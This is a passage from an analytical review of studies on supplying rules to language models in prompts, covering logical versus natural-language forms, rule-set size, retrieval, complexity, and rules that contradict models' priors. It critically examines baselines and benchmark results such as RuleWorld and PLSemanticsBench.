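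Without rules, GPT-4 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-3.5, but with rules the gap shrank to one point. This suggests that the matching software determined most of the answers, although the two models still made different errors. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms but missed 16% of the faults, while GPT-4 caught every fault but 14% of its alarms were false.

The obvious check is to let the software answer by itself, calling a log abnormal whenever a rule matches. Zhang and colleagues don't report that score for the logs as a baseline, but they do report one for their private task of detecting abuse of customer accounts:

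| Method | Precision | Share of abuse found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without rules | 21.4% | 24% | 22.6% |
| XGBoost, a standard program that combines many decision trees | 100% | 80% | 88.9% |
| Mined rules, applied by software | 100% | 88% | 93.6% |
| Language model with the mined rules | 96% | 96% | 96.0% |

Adding rules to the prompt raised the language model's score by 73 points, but the rules alone scored only 2.4 points less than the two together. A reader who saw only the first and last rows of the table could easily conclude that the model had learned to reason about abuse. Every figure for the share of abuse found is a multiple of 4%, so the test may have included as few as 25 cases of abuse. If so, the language model found two more of them than the rules alone did and raised one false alarm.

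These models are now more than three years old. A current model would probably find more of the relations in the documents without help, but it would still lack the local facts behind the game and log rules. Later work on logs has moved the rules out of the prompt. In *LogSemFuse* (2026), a language model proposes rules during training, and ordinary code then checks them against each log without calling the model again. The software keeps the rules that matched to explain why it flagged the log. *CodeAD* (2025) also has language models write detection rules as code. It cites a survey of practitioners in which 75.5% of the tools in use relied on simple rules such as keyword matching, so this approach is close to what companies already do.

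### Why the same rules can help and "degrade"

RLIE's tasks don't allow such an easy shortcut, because a person or a model has to judge whether a rule such as "the tweet has an authentic personal voice" applies. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much newer model than GPT-4, answer with no rules, with the finished rules, with the rules and their regression weights, and with the rules, the weights and the answer of the combiner, RLIE's fitted regression. The last column shows the combiner's own accuracy.

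| Task | No rules | Rules | Rules and weights | Rules, weights and combiner's answer | Combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 53.9% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 70.9% |
| Signs of stress in posts | 64.7% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| More-clicked headline | 61.2% | 66.9% | 65.2% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Machine-written text | 82.4% | 89.6% | 85.2% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
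| More-shared tweet | 63.5% | 64.4% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Average | 64.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 73.5% |

Prompts with rules did better than prompts without them on five of the six tasks. The exception was predicting which papers will be highly cited. Rules lowered accuracy on that task by two points but raised macro-F1, which gives both possible answers equal weight, from 50.0% to 56.2%. The model without rules had probably favoured one of the two answers.

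The baseline again lacked information, because the rules came from up to 200 labelled examples that the plain prompt did not contain. Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt with a few labelled examples instead of rules, which averaged 64.9%, barely better than the plain prompt. The rules scored higher than these examples on five tasks and tied on the sixth. As in the game, the rules may have done better partly because they summarised more data than the few examples in the prompt.

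Yang and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that putting rules in prompts "often degrades performance", because they are comparing the prompts with the combiner, which uses the same rules. Having the language model make the decision instead lowered accuracy on all six tasks, though by only 0.1 points for headlines. Adding the weights to the prompt lowered it further on five of the six. Someone who has rules and no other way to apply them can therefore expect the prompt to help, but someone who already has a fitted combiner is better off using its answer.

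The model presumably has trouble using the weights because it has to judge up to ten rules and combine them numerically in a single answer. Even when the prompt included the combiner's answer, which the model could have copied, it did worse than the combiner on five of the six tasks. In a yes/no task, this means the model was wrong more often than right when it overruled the combiner. On the citation task, it lost seven points by overruling the combiner.

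Even so, the experiment does not show exactly why the combiner does better than the prompt. The combiner has fitted weights, but it also uses a separate model call for every rule on every case, whereas the prompt presents all the rules together. Two tests could separate these advantages, but Yang and colleagues report neither. One would give the model the individual verdicts and ask only for the final decision, and the other would replace the weights with a simple majority vote.

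They repeated the comparison with two Qwen models. Across those twelve results, the combiner beat the rules-only prompt ten times, tied once and lost once, by 0.1 points. The weights had a less consistent effect, lowering accuracy seven times and raising it four times. The Qwen results include no scores without rules, so only the DeepSeek results support the finding that rules beat a plain prompt.

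The combiner also gave more realistic probabilities. Yang and colleagues measured the average gap between each method's confidence and its accuracy. For the tweets, this gap was 0.12 for the combiner and 0.48 for the prompt with rules. The combiner did better on five tasks and worse on machine-written text. However, to get a probability from the language model, the researchers made it answer in a single token, without the step-by-step reasoning used with the ordinary prompt. This may have made the prompt look worse than it would in normal use.

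### The same rule book in a logical form

In RuAG and RLIE, the plain prompt lacked both the rules and the data behind them. The experiments in *LOGicalThought* come closer to testing the effect of logical form, because some baselines included the original rule book. Each question has guidelines, a scenario and a claim, and the model decides whether the claim follows, is contradicted or is left open. The subjects are contracts, US tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons.

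The system first asks a language model to select the guidelines that matter for the question. The model then builds a graph of the concepts and facts involved and translates it into a program for ErgoAI, a solver that supports rules with exceptions. Software fixes simple syntax errors and discards any lines that still don't compile. The solver then runs queries on what remains. Finally, the language model receives the graph, the program and any answers from the solver, and decides the case. Averaged over six models from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek R1, the accuracies were:

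| Subject | No document | Full document | Chain of thought | Logical context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 42% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| US tax law | 60% | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Clinical trials | 55% | 68% | 71% | 74% |
| Dungeons & Dragons | 62% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Average | 55% | 66% | 69% | 74% |

Supplying the document added about 12 points on average, and converting it into the logical context added another 7. Comparing the logical context only with the first column would have shown a gain of 19 points, most of which came from having the guidelines. Tax law is the exception. The document helped little there, and two of the models did worse with it, perhaps because they already knew some of the law or could not find the right provision in a long statute.

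Logical notation does not account for all of the remaining 7 points. The document baseline had the same guidelines, but the relevant ones were not picked out for it, and it had no solver's answers and fewer passes over the problem. Chain of thought narrows the gap to about 5 points. The researchers also tested the parts of their context separately. The logic program with the solver's answers averaged 70.4% and the graph alone 69.4%, both hardly better than chain of thought at 69.2%. Only the two together reached 73.8%. It isn't clear why they help so much more in combination.

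Stronger models gained less from the full context. It beat the best baseline by an average of about 6 points for the two smallest models and about 1 point for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering. It lowered accuracy in three of the eight results for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. On contracts, DeepSeek R1 scored 70.2% with the full context and 70.1% with the plain document.

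The questions also favour a logical approach. In a pilot study, newer models answered 90% to 95% of the original questions correctly with simple prompts, which left little room for improvement. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite these questions with negations, conditions and exceptions, then checked that the new versions were harder for two older language models. This is reasonable for a study of exceptions, but the gains apply to questions designed to be logically difficult.

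### Axioms about pizza

An *ontology* is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, usually written in a restricted part of first-order logic. The Pizza Ontology, a well-known teaching example, contains about 800 logical statements, or axioms. Some specify which toppings a pizza has, and others rule out overlap between two classes, such as meat toppings and cheese toppings. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues put the whole ontology in the prompts of six models and asked 51 questions.

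Each answer's score measures how close its meaning is to that of a reference answer. Giving the models the ontology in its usual file format raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B from 45.7% to 60.3% and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 46.4% to 55.2%. Telling the models to concentrate on pizza, without giving them the ontology, added at most 1.3 points. With the ontology, the score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 39.7% to 34.7%, probably because it could not process such a long formal text.

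Many of these questions were unfair to the baseline. One asks which pizzas use a "ThinAndCrispyBase", and the expected answer is the three pizzas that the ontology lists under that name. A model without the ontology might describe thin-crust pizzas well and still score poorly. The gains were largest where the model only had to look something up. On questions about particular pizzas, Qwen2.5-7B went from 51.2% to 82.3%. Results were mixed on questions that required combining several axioms. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 33.9% to 45.4%, but Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 46.2% to 36.0%. There were only six such questions, so a couple of answers could account for much of the change.

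Similarity is also a poor measure of correctness. A short "yes" and a full sentence that means "yes" may look different, while a list with one wrong topping looks very similar to the right list. When two people answered the questions from the ontology, their answers agreed in only 48% of cases by the similarity method, but in 76% when GPT-4o judged them with access to the ontology. The study is decent evidence that larger models can retrieve facts from axioms in a prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether they can reason with those axioms.

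### Medicine, tables and driving

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that were harder to guess. The task was to assign lung cancer patients to one of nine treatment scenarios. Both versions of the prompt contained the same structured facts about the patient, including the correct stage of the disease. One listed only the scenario names, and the other added the guideline's entry rules word for word. These rules form an ordered list. For a patient whose cancer has spread to distant organs, for example, the first question is whether the tumour has a mutation that drives its growth, and the next is whether it has progressed after earlier treatment.

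With the rules, the share of patients assigned to the correct scenario rose from 38.3% to 59.5%. Among patients whose cancer had spread, it rose from 4.9% to 49.1%, while among the others it stayed at about 69%. For the others, the scenario names may have been enough, since a name like "resectable" already indicates who belongs in it. For patients whose cancer had spread, the model was evidently repeating the same kind of mistake without the rules, since 4.9% is below the 11% that random guessing among nine scenarios would give. Rules seem especially useful for correcting repeated mistakes like this.

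Both prompts gave the same patient facts, which makes this cleaner than most comparisons, but only one included the guideline. The "correct" scenario also came from what the treating doctors had planned, and doctors don't always follow the guideline. Even software that applied the entry rules exactly agreed with the doctors in only 79.9% of cases, so the maximum to compare 59.5% against is closer to 80% than 100%. More elaborate prompts did no better, with 58.3% after adding chain of thought to the rules and 35.4% after also adding nine worked examples. The models in the study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might use the examples better.

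Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied scores that intensive care units use to measure how ill a patient is. One of them, SAPS-II, gives points for age, heart rate and other measurements. The prompts contained the scoring rules and one worked patient. Llama-3.1-70B still assigned the right points for age in only 20% of cases and for heart rate in 55%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 17% for age and 85% for heart rate. Software checked the outputs, so some of these errors may be failures to follow the required format.

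Staniek and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked cases that applied the rules to patients without stating them in general form. It assigned the points for both age and heart rate correctly every time. This shows that a model without the rules in its prompt can beat larger models that have them, if it learned to apply the rules beforehand. However, the comparison is between different models, and the trained one had seen far more worked cases than the prompted models, which were given only one. No prompted model answered without the rules, so the study doesn't show how much the rules helped.

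*Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes InsightTab, a system for making predictions from tables of data. InsightTab uses XGBoost to sort a small set of labelled rows into groups of similar rows, asks GPT-4 Turbo to summarise each group in rules, and adds the merged rules to the prompt with some easy examples. It then looks for harder rows that the predicting model gets wrong and writes further rules about them. The tasks include predicting income and heart disease from 16 to 128 labelled rows.

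Averaged over nine data sets, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 51.8% as a basic classifier and 62.8% with InsightTab. Mistral 7B improved from 30.5% to 64.8%. XGBoost, trained on the same labelled rows, scored 52.5%, so much of the language model's advantage over it probably comes from what it had learned earlier about income and heart disease. TabLLM, another way of using language models on tables, reached 60.0% with GPT-3.5 without InsightTab's rules. Everything InsightTab adds, including its choice of examples, therefore gave it a lead over TabLLM of 2.8 points with GPT-3.5 and 9.2 points with Mistral.

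*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests models on road scenes from different countries, compares prompts containing the right traffic rule with prompts containing a rule from the same country's handbook that does not apply. On questions about local rules, the strongest general-purpose models scored 58% to 63% with the right rule and 40% to 46% with the wrong one. Both prompts contain a traffic rule, so the difference can't come merely from the presence of a rule or from a reminder to think about local law. But the wrong rule can mislead the model and push its score below what it would get with no rule, so the gap of roughly 17 points probably overstates how much the right rule helps.

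## Tests of how rules are written and how many are supplied

RuleWorld, the benchmark Yu and colleagues built for *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, lets researchers change the form of the rules without changing their content. They can also change how many irrelevant rules surround the ones needed to answer a question, while keeping the question the same.

### An invented world

RuleWorld contains 4.94 million rules about imaginary creatures, of which the experiments used about 100,000. A program generated them from lists of creatures, body parts, actions, places and states, and wrote each one as a formula and as a sentence (the arrow ⇒ means the same as →):

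| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| If A is a tiny cat, it has 4 strong horns. | Tiny_cat(A) ⇒ Has(Strong_horn, 4) |
| If A chases B, B will enter bridge. | Chase(A, B) ⇒ Enter(B, Bridge) |
| If A is in desert, A will be slightly disappointed. | Desert(A) ⇒ Slightly_disappointed(A) |

The program also filtered out conflicts, so unlike in most real policies, no rule overrides another the way the gold exception overrides the baggage fee.

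The questions come in three kinds. A *single-rule* question might be "How many strong horns does a tiny cat have?" A *parallel* question joins up to four separate questions and needs two to eight rules in all. Each correct item earns partial credit if the list of answers has the right length. A *multi-hop* question needs a chain of two to four steps.

These formulas are looser than the ones for the baggage policy. They have no quantifiers, and the head of the first one leaves out the animal that has the horns. They also describe changes over time. In RuleWorld, an owl with nine teeth that loses three has six, whereas in classical logic the statement that it has nine would remain true. The benchmark therefore compares rules written as sentences with rules written in a logic-like shorthand, which is probably closer to what people put in prompts than strict first-order logic.

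### Formulas or sentences?

Yu and colleagues put 1,000 rules in the prompt, in one form or the other, and tested ten models. Four of the stronger ones scored as follows:

| Model | Single rule: formulas | Single rule: sentences | Parallel: formulas | Parallel: sentences | Multi-hop: formulas | Multi-hop: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 90% | 78% | 72% | 35% | 38% |
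| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 100% | 76% | 76% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 86% | 91% | 35% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 83% | 91% | 86% | 51% | 64% |

Neither formulas nor sentences were better in every test. GPT-5.5 did much better with formulas on single rules and much better with sentences on chains. For all four models, the average scores over the three kinds of question differed by no more than about half a point between the two forms. Across all ten models and the three kinds of question, sentences did better in 18 of the 30 comparisons, formulas did better in 11, and one was a tie.

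Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The test had 50 questions for each of eleven sub-tasks in each form, so a single-rule score is based on 50 questions, a parallel score on 350 and a multi-hop score on 150. With samples of that size, a difference generally has to reach 12 to 20 points on single-rule questions, about 11 on multi-hop questions and about 6 on parallel questions to be unlikely to be due to chance.

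GPT-5.5's 18-point gap on single rules is the difference between 49 and 40 correct answers. If the two forms were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. But the table contains twelve comparisons, and the chance that at least one would show such a gap by luck is about 9%. The 11-point gap on chains is weaker evidence, since a gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

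Even these calculations are approximate. Some scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude, such as 31.5% on three-step chains, aren't possible with 50 questions marked simply right or wrong, so the number of questions or runs was evidently different for these two models. Yu and colleagues report margins of error only for methods built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

A clearer pattern appears with 100 rules. On multi-hop questions, eight of the ten models did better with sentences than with formulas, one did worse and one tied. DeepSeek scored 78% with sentences and 54% with formulas, a gap too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 scored 73% with sentences and 46% with formulas.

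The answer key may partly explain why formulas did worse on chains. In one question, a huge cat believes a medium duck, and the model must work out how many muddy livers the duck then has. By the rules, the duck enters a royal court, becomes severely depressed and gets 2 eternal souls. Medium ducks start with 10 muddy livers, and a duck that gains 1 eternal soul gets 3 more muddy livers. To reach the expected answer of 16, the model must treat "get" as "gain" and add 3 livers for each soul, but the prompt includes neither instruction.

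One model answered 10, reasoning that the duck "gets" souls while the rule is about "gaining" them. Yu and colleagues count this as an error, although a solver would also treat two differently named predicates as distinct. In another case, the model treated gaining something as getting it but applied the rule once instead of three times, which was also wrong according to the answer key. A formula such as Get_Eternal_soul(A, 2) presumably makes the strict reading more likely than a sentence does, since "get" and "gain" are near-synonyms in English. The use of formulas can't be the only cause, because the model that treated the two words as different was given the rules as sentences.

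Unstated conventions would also help explain some odd scores. With 100 formulas, Claude answered 52% of the two-step chains correctly and 97.5% of the three-step ones, a gap that chain length does not easily explain. The lesson for prompt writers is to use one word for each thing and to state whether a rule applies once or per unit. An airline's rule about "each additional bag" needs the same care in either form.

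In *On the logical skills of large language models*, Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025) generate statements about sets, which avoids disputes over what a rule means. One such statement might be that sets X, Y and Z exist such that X is an element of Y, Y is an element of Z, and Z is an element of X. This is false because membership can't run in a circle in standard set theory. Without the last condition, it would be true. They prove that, in general, a statement of this type is true exactly when no circle of relations in it includes "is an element of" or "is a subset of but not equal to".

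A program can therefore generate statements of any difficulty along with their correct answers. The study also compares different encodings of the same formulas. This design is cleaner than RuleWorld's because the content stays the same and nobody has to translate a vague sentence. However, the models only judge whether a statement is true. They don't have to find a rule and apply it to a case, so the encoding that works best for these statements may not be the best for a policy.

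### Symbols in the reasoning instead of the rules

Another option is to leave the rules as sentences and write the model's reasoning in symbols. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, number the rules and show the model a few solved examples in a notation that resembles a computer program. The examples start with an empty list of known facts, called KB for "knowledge base". Each step names the facts and the rule it uses, states the new fact and adds it to the list. A final line, labelled "Validate", compares the list with the question. In Ana's case, a step would combine "bag1 weighs 26 kg" with Rule 1 and add "bag1 is overweight" to the KB.

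The model writes all of this in a single pass, without a solver or further calls. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with ordinary chain of thought, also taught by examples, on four sets of logic problems:

| Model | ProofWriter: plain | ProofWriter: symbols | ProntoQA: plain | ProntoQA: symbols | LogicalDeduction: plain | LogicalDeduction: symbols | FOLIO: plain | FOLIO: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
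| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 69% | 74% | 89% | 58% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 79% | 96% | 97% | 73% | 77% | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 77% | 97% | 98% | 82% | 86% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 77% | 91% | 100% | 73% | 86% | 68% | 75% |

The gains are largest on ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems with many short rules, chains of up to five steps, and answers of true, false or uncertain. With plain chain of thought, models invented rules, looped, or failed to stop at the right point. A running list of facts helps with the last two problems because it shows when a step has produced no new fact. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the list from the examples, accuracy fell. For Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement came from questions whose correct answer was "uncertain", which the model had previously tended to call true or false.

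On FOLIO, all three open models did worse with the symbols. The set has only 204 questions, and the two smaller models each lost about one point, or two questions, while Qwen3-14B lost 18 questions. Experts wrote FOLIO about real people and things. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain chain of thought brought in outside knowledge, for instance that the tennis player Djokovic is a famous athlete, while the symbolic version kept to the stated rules. An airline would usually prefer a model that keeps to the stated rules, unless its policy leaves out something that everyone is supposed to know.

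The experiment doesn't show that the symbols themselves caused the gains. The symbolic examples also teach the model to search step by step, keep a list and check the question at the end. Examples that taught the same procedure in plain sentences might have worked as well, but the study didn't include any. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may keep track of facts without being shown how.

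### From 100 rules to 1,000

The number of rules made a more consistent difference than their form. These are averages over RuleWorld's eleven sub-tasks, calculated from the reported scores:

| Model | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 46% | 85% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 67% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 66% | 81% | 65% |
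| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 73% | 87% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 80% | 91% | 80% |

Every model lost accuracy in both forms, but the size of the loss varied greatly. Qwen3-32B matched the others at 100 rules but was far behind them at 1,000. A trial with a small rule set can therefore be misleading about which model will handle a large one.

The loss also depended on how many rules a question needed and whether the model had to find them in sequence. GPT-5.1 answered 96% of single-rule questions correctly whether the prompt held 100 formulas or 1,000. On parallel questions that needed eight rules, its score dropped from 95% to 59%. Claude stayed at about 95% on those questions but fell from 97.5% to 72% on three-step chains.

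The prompt was probably well within these models' input limits, since a thousand rules of this length come to perhaps 15,000 tokens. But adding rules increases both the length of the prompt and the number of distracting rules, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Padding the prompt with text that contains no rules would be a useful control.

With only the required rules in the prompt, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 scored 74% to 90%. With 100 rules, they scored 77% to 88%. So at least one of them, in one of the forms, did no better with only the required rules than with dozens of irrelevant ones added. At 100 rules, most errors must come from applying rules, or from conventions like the one about "get" and "gain". At 1,000 rules, failing to find the required ones becomes a major cause of errors.

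Putting about a hundred short, consistent rules in a prompt lowers these models' scores only slightly, but a thousand rules lower them by 5 to 37 points. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones released since can probably handle more rules. Rules in real policies are also longer than RuleWorld's one-line rules and refer to one another, which should make them harder to find.

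### Why search software misses the rules

The obvious remedy for too many rules is to have software select the relevant ones. Yu and colleagues tried three common methods: matching keywords, comparing meanings with a neural network, and a hybrid that combines the rankings from both. Each method passed its 100 best matches to Qwen2.5-7B.

The model scored about the same when the hybrid method chose 100 of the 1,000 rules as when the prompt included them all. With formulas, it scored 35% on the chosen rules and 37% on the full set. With sentences, it scored 35% and 34%. The same model scored 51% with formulas and 56% with sentences on the tests with only 100 rules in total, so the hybrid method's scores were evidently low because it left out rules the questions needed. The 100 rules it chose included 79% of the needed formulas and 76% of the needed sentences. When it had 10,000 rules to choose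 from, those shares fell to 50% and 59%.

The question about the duck mentions a duck, a cat, belief and muddy livers. Nothing in it resembles the rule that being in a royal court causes depression, or the rule that depression brings eternal souls. A search based on the question's wording is unlikely to return either rule, just as a search for Ana's bag might miss the fee rule. On three-step chains with 1,000 rules, the hybrid method led to no correct answers in either form.

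With 10,000 rules to search, all three search methods found sentences more easily than formulas, probably because the questions were in English. The gap was widest for the keyword method, which found 37% of the right sentences and 4% of the right formulas when it could return only as many rules as the question needed. Someone who wants formulas in the prompt can still store each formula with its matching sentence and search the sentences.

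Two methods that searched again after each step, for up to four rounds, reached only 20% and 18% accuracy with 10,000 rules, even though repeated searching should help with chains. Both used Qwen2.5-7B to decide what to look for next, and a stronger model would probably search better.

### DynaRule, a trained alternative

Yu and colleagues propose DynaRule, a system designed to avoid both long prompts and separate search software. It converts each rule into numerical vectors and inserts these directly into the store where the language model keeps its processed text. Small trained components translate the vectors into a form the model can use. The researchers also train the model to produce a search marker whenever it needs another rule. The marker triggers a new search based on the reasoning so far, and the rules it finds replace the previous ones.

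With 1,000 rules, DynaRule averaged 89% across the three kinds of question, with rules written both as formulas and as sentences, although it was built on the small Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the prompted models, averaged 78%. With 10,000 rules, DynaRule's average fell to 57%, and it answered only 14% of four-step chains correctly with formulas and 24% with sentences.

The comparison with Claude is uneven because DynaRule learned from 111,200 RuleWorld questions with worked solutions, while the prompted models saw no worked examples. These solutions showed DynaRule how to multiply and that "get" counts as "gain". DynaRule had also trained on the same pool of rules that the test used, though it hadn't simply memorised them. With 10,000 rules, its accuracy was 50% on rules it had never seen, instead of 57%, and accuracy often fell to zero when the researchers removed the correct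 rules.

Such training may be worthwhile for an organisation with thousands of stable rules and its own copy of an open model. The method changes the model's internal workings, so it can't be used on a model available only through a company's website or programming interface.

### When the rules themselves are complicated

Counting rules treats a one-line rule and a tangle of conditions alike. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang and colleagues give each problem a complexity score instead:

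complexity = √(Σ weight × count + 2h)

The sum covers the logical symbols in the problem, and h is the number of reasoning steps. Each "and" or "or" has a weight of 1, each quantifier or "not" 2, each "if … then" 3, and each "either … or, but not both" 3.5. The researchers chose the weights that best matched the models' accuracy.

For example, in the strict baggage policy, the overweight rule has one quantifier and one arrow, for 5 points. The revised fee rule and the gold exception each have two quantifiers, two "ands", one "not" and one arrow, for 11 points each. Ana's case takes two steps, which adds 4. The total is 31, and its square root is about 5.6.

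The problems ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, so guessing gives about 33%. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into nine groups from simplest to most complex. Three of their sixteen models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
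| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |

The paper compares the drop in accuracy to water suddenly freezing. That fits Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy fell about 25 points between the sixth and seventh groups, to the level of guessing. The other two models declined more gradually and stayed above that level on the hardest problems. A team can't count on accuracy holding steady up to a clear threshold of complexity, and would do better to test its own model on cases as complicated as the real ones.

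More complex problems also tend to have more premises (the facts and rules supplied), so Zhang and colleagues compared problems with similar numbers of premises. Accuracy still fell as complexity increased. It dropped from 97% for the simplest problems to 85% for the most complex among those with one to five premises, and from 78% to 50% among those with 14 to 17.

However, the complexity score correlates with accuracy only slightly more strongly than the number of reasoning steps does. Before the square root is taken, the score's correlation with accuracy is −0.39, compared with −0.37 for the number of steps. Both correlations are modest, so both measures miss much of what makes a problem hard. Someone comparing two drafts of a policy could count the steps needed to reach a decision instead of calculating the score.

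These problems give every premise both as a formula and as a sentence, so results on them can't show which form works better in a prompt. The researchers did compare the two forms in training. Qwen2.5-7B improved after training on sentences and got markedly worse after training on formulas alone. Blending the two trained models, with more weight on the one trained on sentences, gave the best result.

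Asking for written reasoning (chain of thought) didn't solve the problem of complexity either. For Qwen2.5-7B without extra training, it raised accuracy from 61% to 76% on the least complex third of the scale and from 50% to 58% in the middle, but by less than one point, to 39%, on the most complex problems.

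## Tests with rules that are wrong or contradict what the model learned

A correct answer about Ana's bag can come from the gold exception in the prompt or from the model's prior. Changing the rule while leaving the facts alone separates the two:

| Exception in the prompt | Model that applies the rules | Model that relies on its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gold members owe no fee | No fee | No fee |
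| None | Fee | No fee |
| Gold members owe a double fee | Double fee | No fee |

A team that tests its prompt only with the airline's real rules covers only the first row. The last row is the hardest test because the model's prior favors a wrong answer. With RuleWorld's invented rules, the model just lacks a useful prior.

Changing the facts instead of the rule is a less conclusive test of whether a model follows the rule. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to pick an action under a stated policy. They used pairs of cases that differed in one condition, such as whether a payment request came before or after a deadline. The trained model got both cases right in 98.7% of the pairs, up from 30%. But it could have learned a fixed procedure, such as "past the deadline means deny", and ignored the stated policy. To settle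 this, Rajput and colleagues propose keeping the facts and options fixed, changing only the rule, and adding versions with the rule deleted or shuffled. They had not yet run this control.

### A language in which plus means minus

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed the rules for eleven models. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, contains programs in a small language similar to C, along with formal rules for running them. The model has to predict the final value of every variable. The rule for addition is roughly:

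⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ = v₁ + v₂

Here σ records the current value of each variable. The first plus sign is a symbol in the program, and the second means ordinary addition. The rule replaces the expression "v₁ + v₂" with the sum of the two numbers.

In the swapped version, the same mark calls for subtraction, so the condition becomes v₃ = v₁ − v₂. Minus now means plus, and multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or" also trade places. A two-line program then gives different results:

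| Program | Standard meaning | Swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 + 2 | 7 + 2, so x is 9 | 7 − 2, so x is 5 |
| y = x - 3 | 9 − 3, so y is 6 | 5 + 3, so y is 8 |

A model that applies the new rule on the first line but the usual one on the second gets 5 − 3 = 2, which is wrong under either meaning.

Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely encountered. If ▲ stands for one of these letters and the rules define it as addition, then 7 ▲ 2 is 9. The program behaves as before, but the model has to get the meaning of ▲ from the rules.

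The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied rules and assume they are correct. The researchers wrote two systems of rules: a coarse one with 36 rules, mostly one per operation, and a fine one with 78, which breaks operations into smaller steps. The test programs were 162 short pieces of code, adapted by hand from real code, with a median of 19 lines. The percentages below show how often each model predicted all the final values correctly. The first four models used chain of thought, and the other seven are reasoning models, such as o3-mini.

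| Model | No rules | Coarse: standard | Coarse: swapped | Coarse: unknown symbols | Fine: standard | Fine: swapped | Fine: unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 65 | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
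| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The abstract reports up to 90% accuracy under standard rules, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules change and the programs get more complex. The individual results vary more widely. Four models scored 98% or higher with the standard rules, and swapping the meanings lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 92 points.

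A model that ignores the new meanings altogether would probably still score 2% to 4%, because a few programs may end the same way under the old and new meanings. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o mini from 26% to 78% with the standard coarse rules, but with swapped meanings all four ordinary models stayed below 10% with or without it.

Unknown symbols hurt performance less than swapped ones, presumably because the model has no learned meaning to override. They also make a cleaner comparison, because a swapped "less than" can keep a loop from starting or from ever stopping, which changes how hard the program is. GPT-4o mini did no better when the researchers replaced the rare letters with symbols that take a single token each, which suggests that the trouble didn't come just from the software splitting those letters into many tokens.

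The system used to write the rules strongly affected some models' scores. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B scored 71% with the coarse rules and 7% with the fine ones, although the programs were the same. For o3-mini, the fine rules worked better. A model's score on one version of a rule set may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will handle another version with the same meaning.

### Could the models read the rules?

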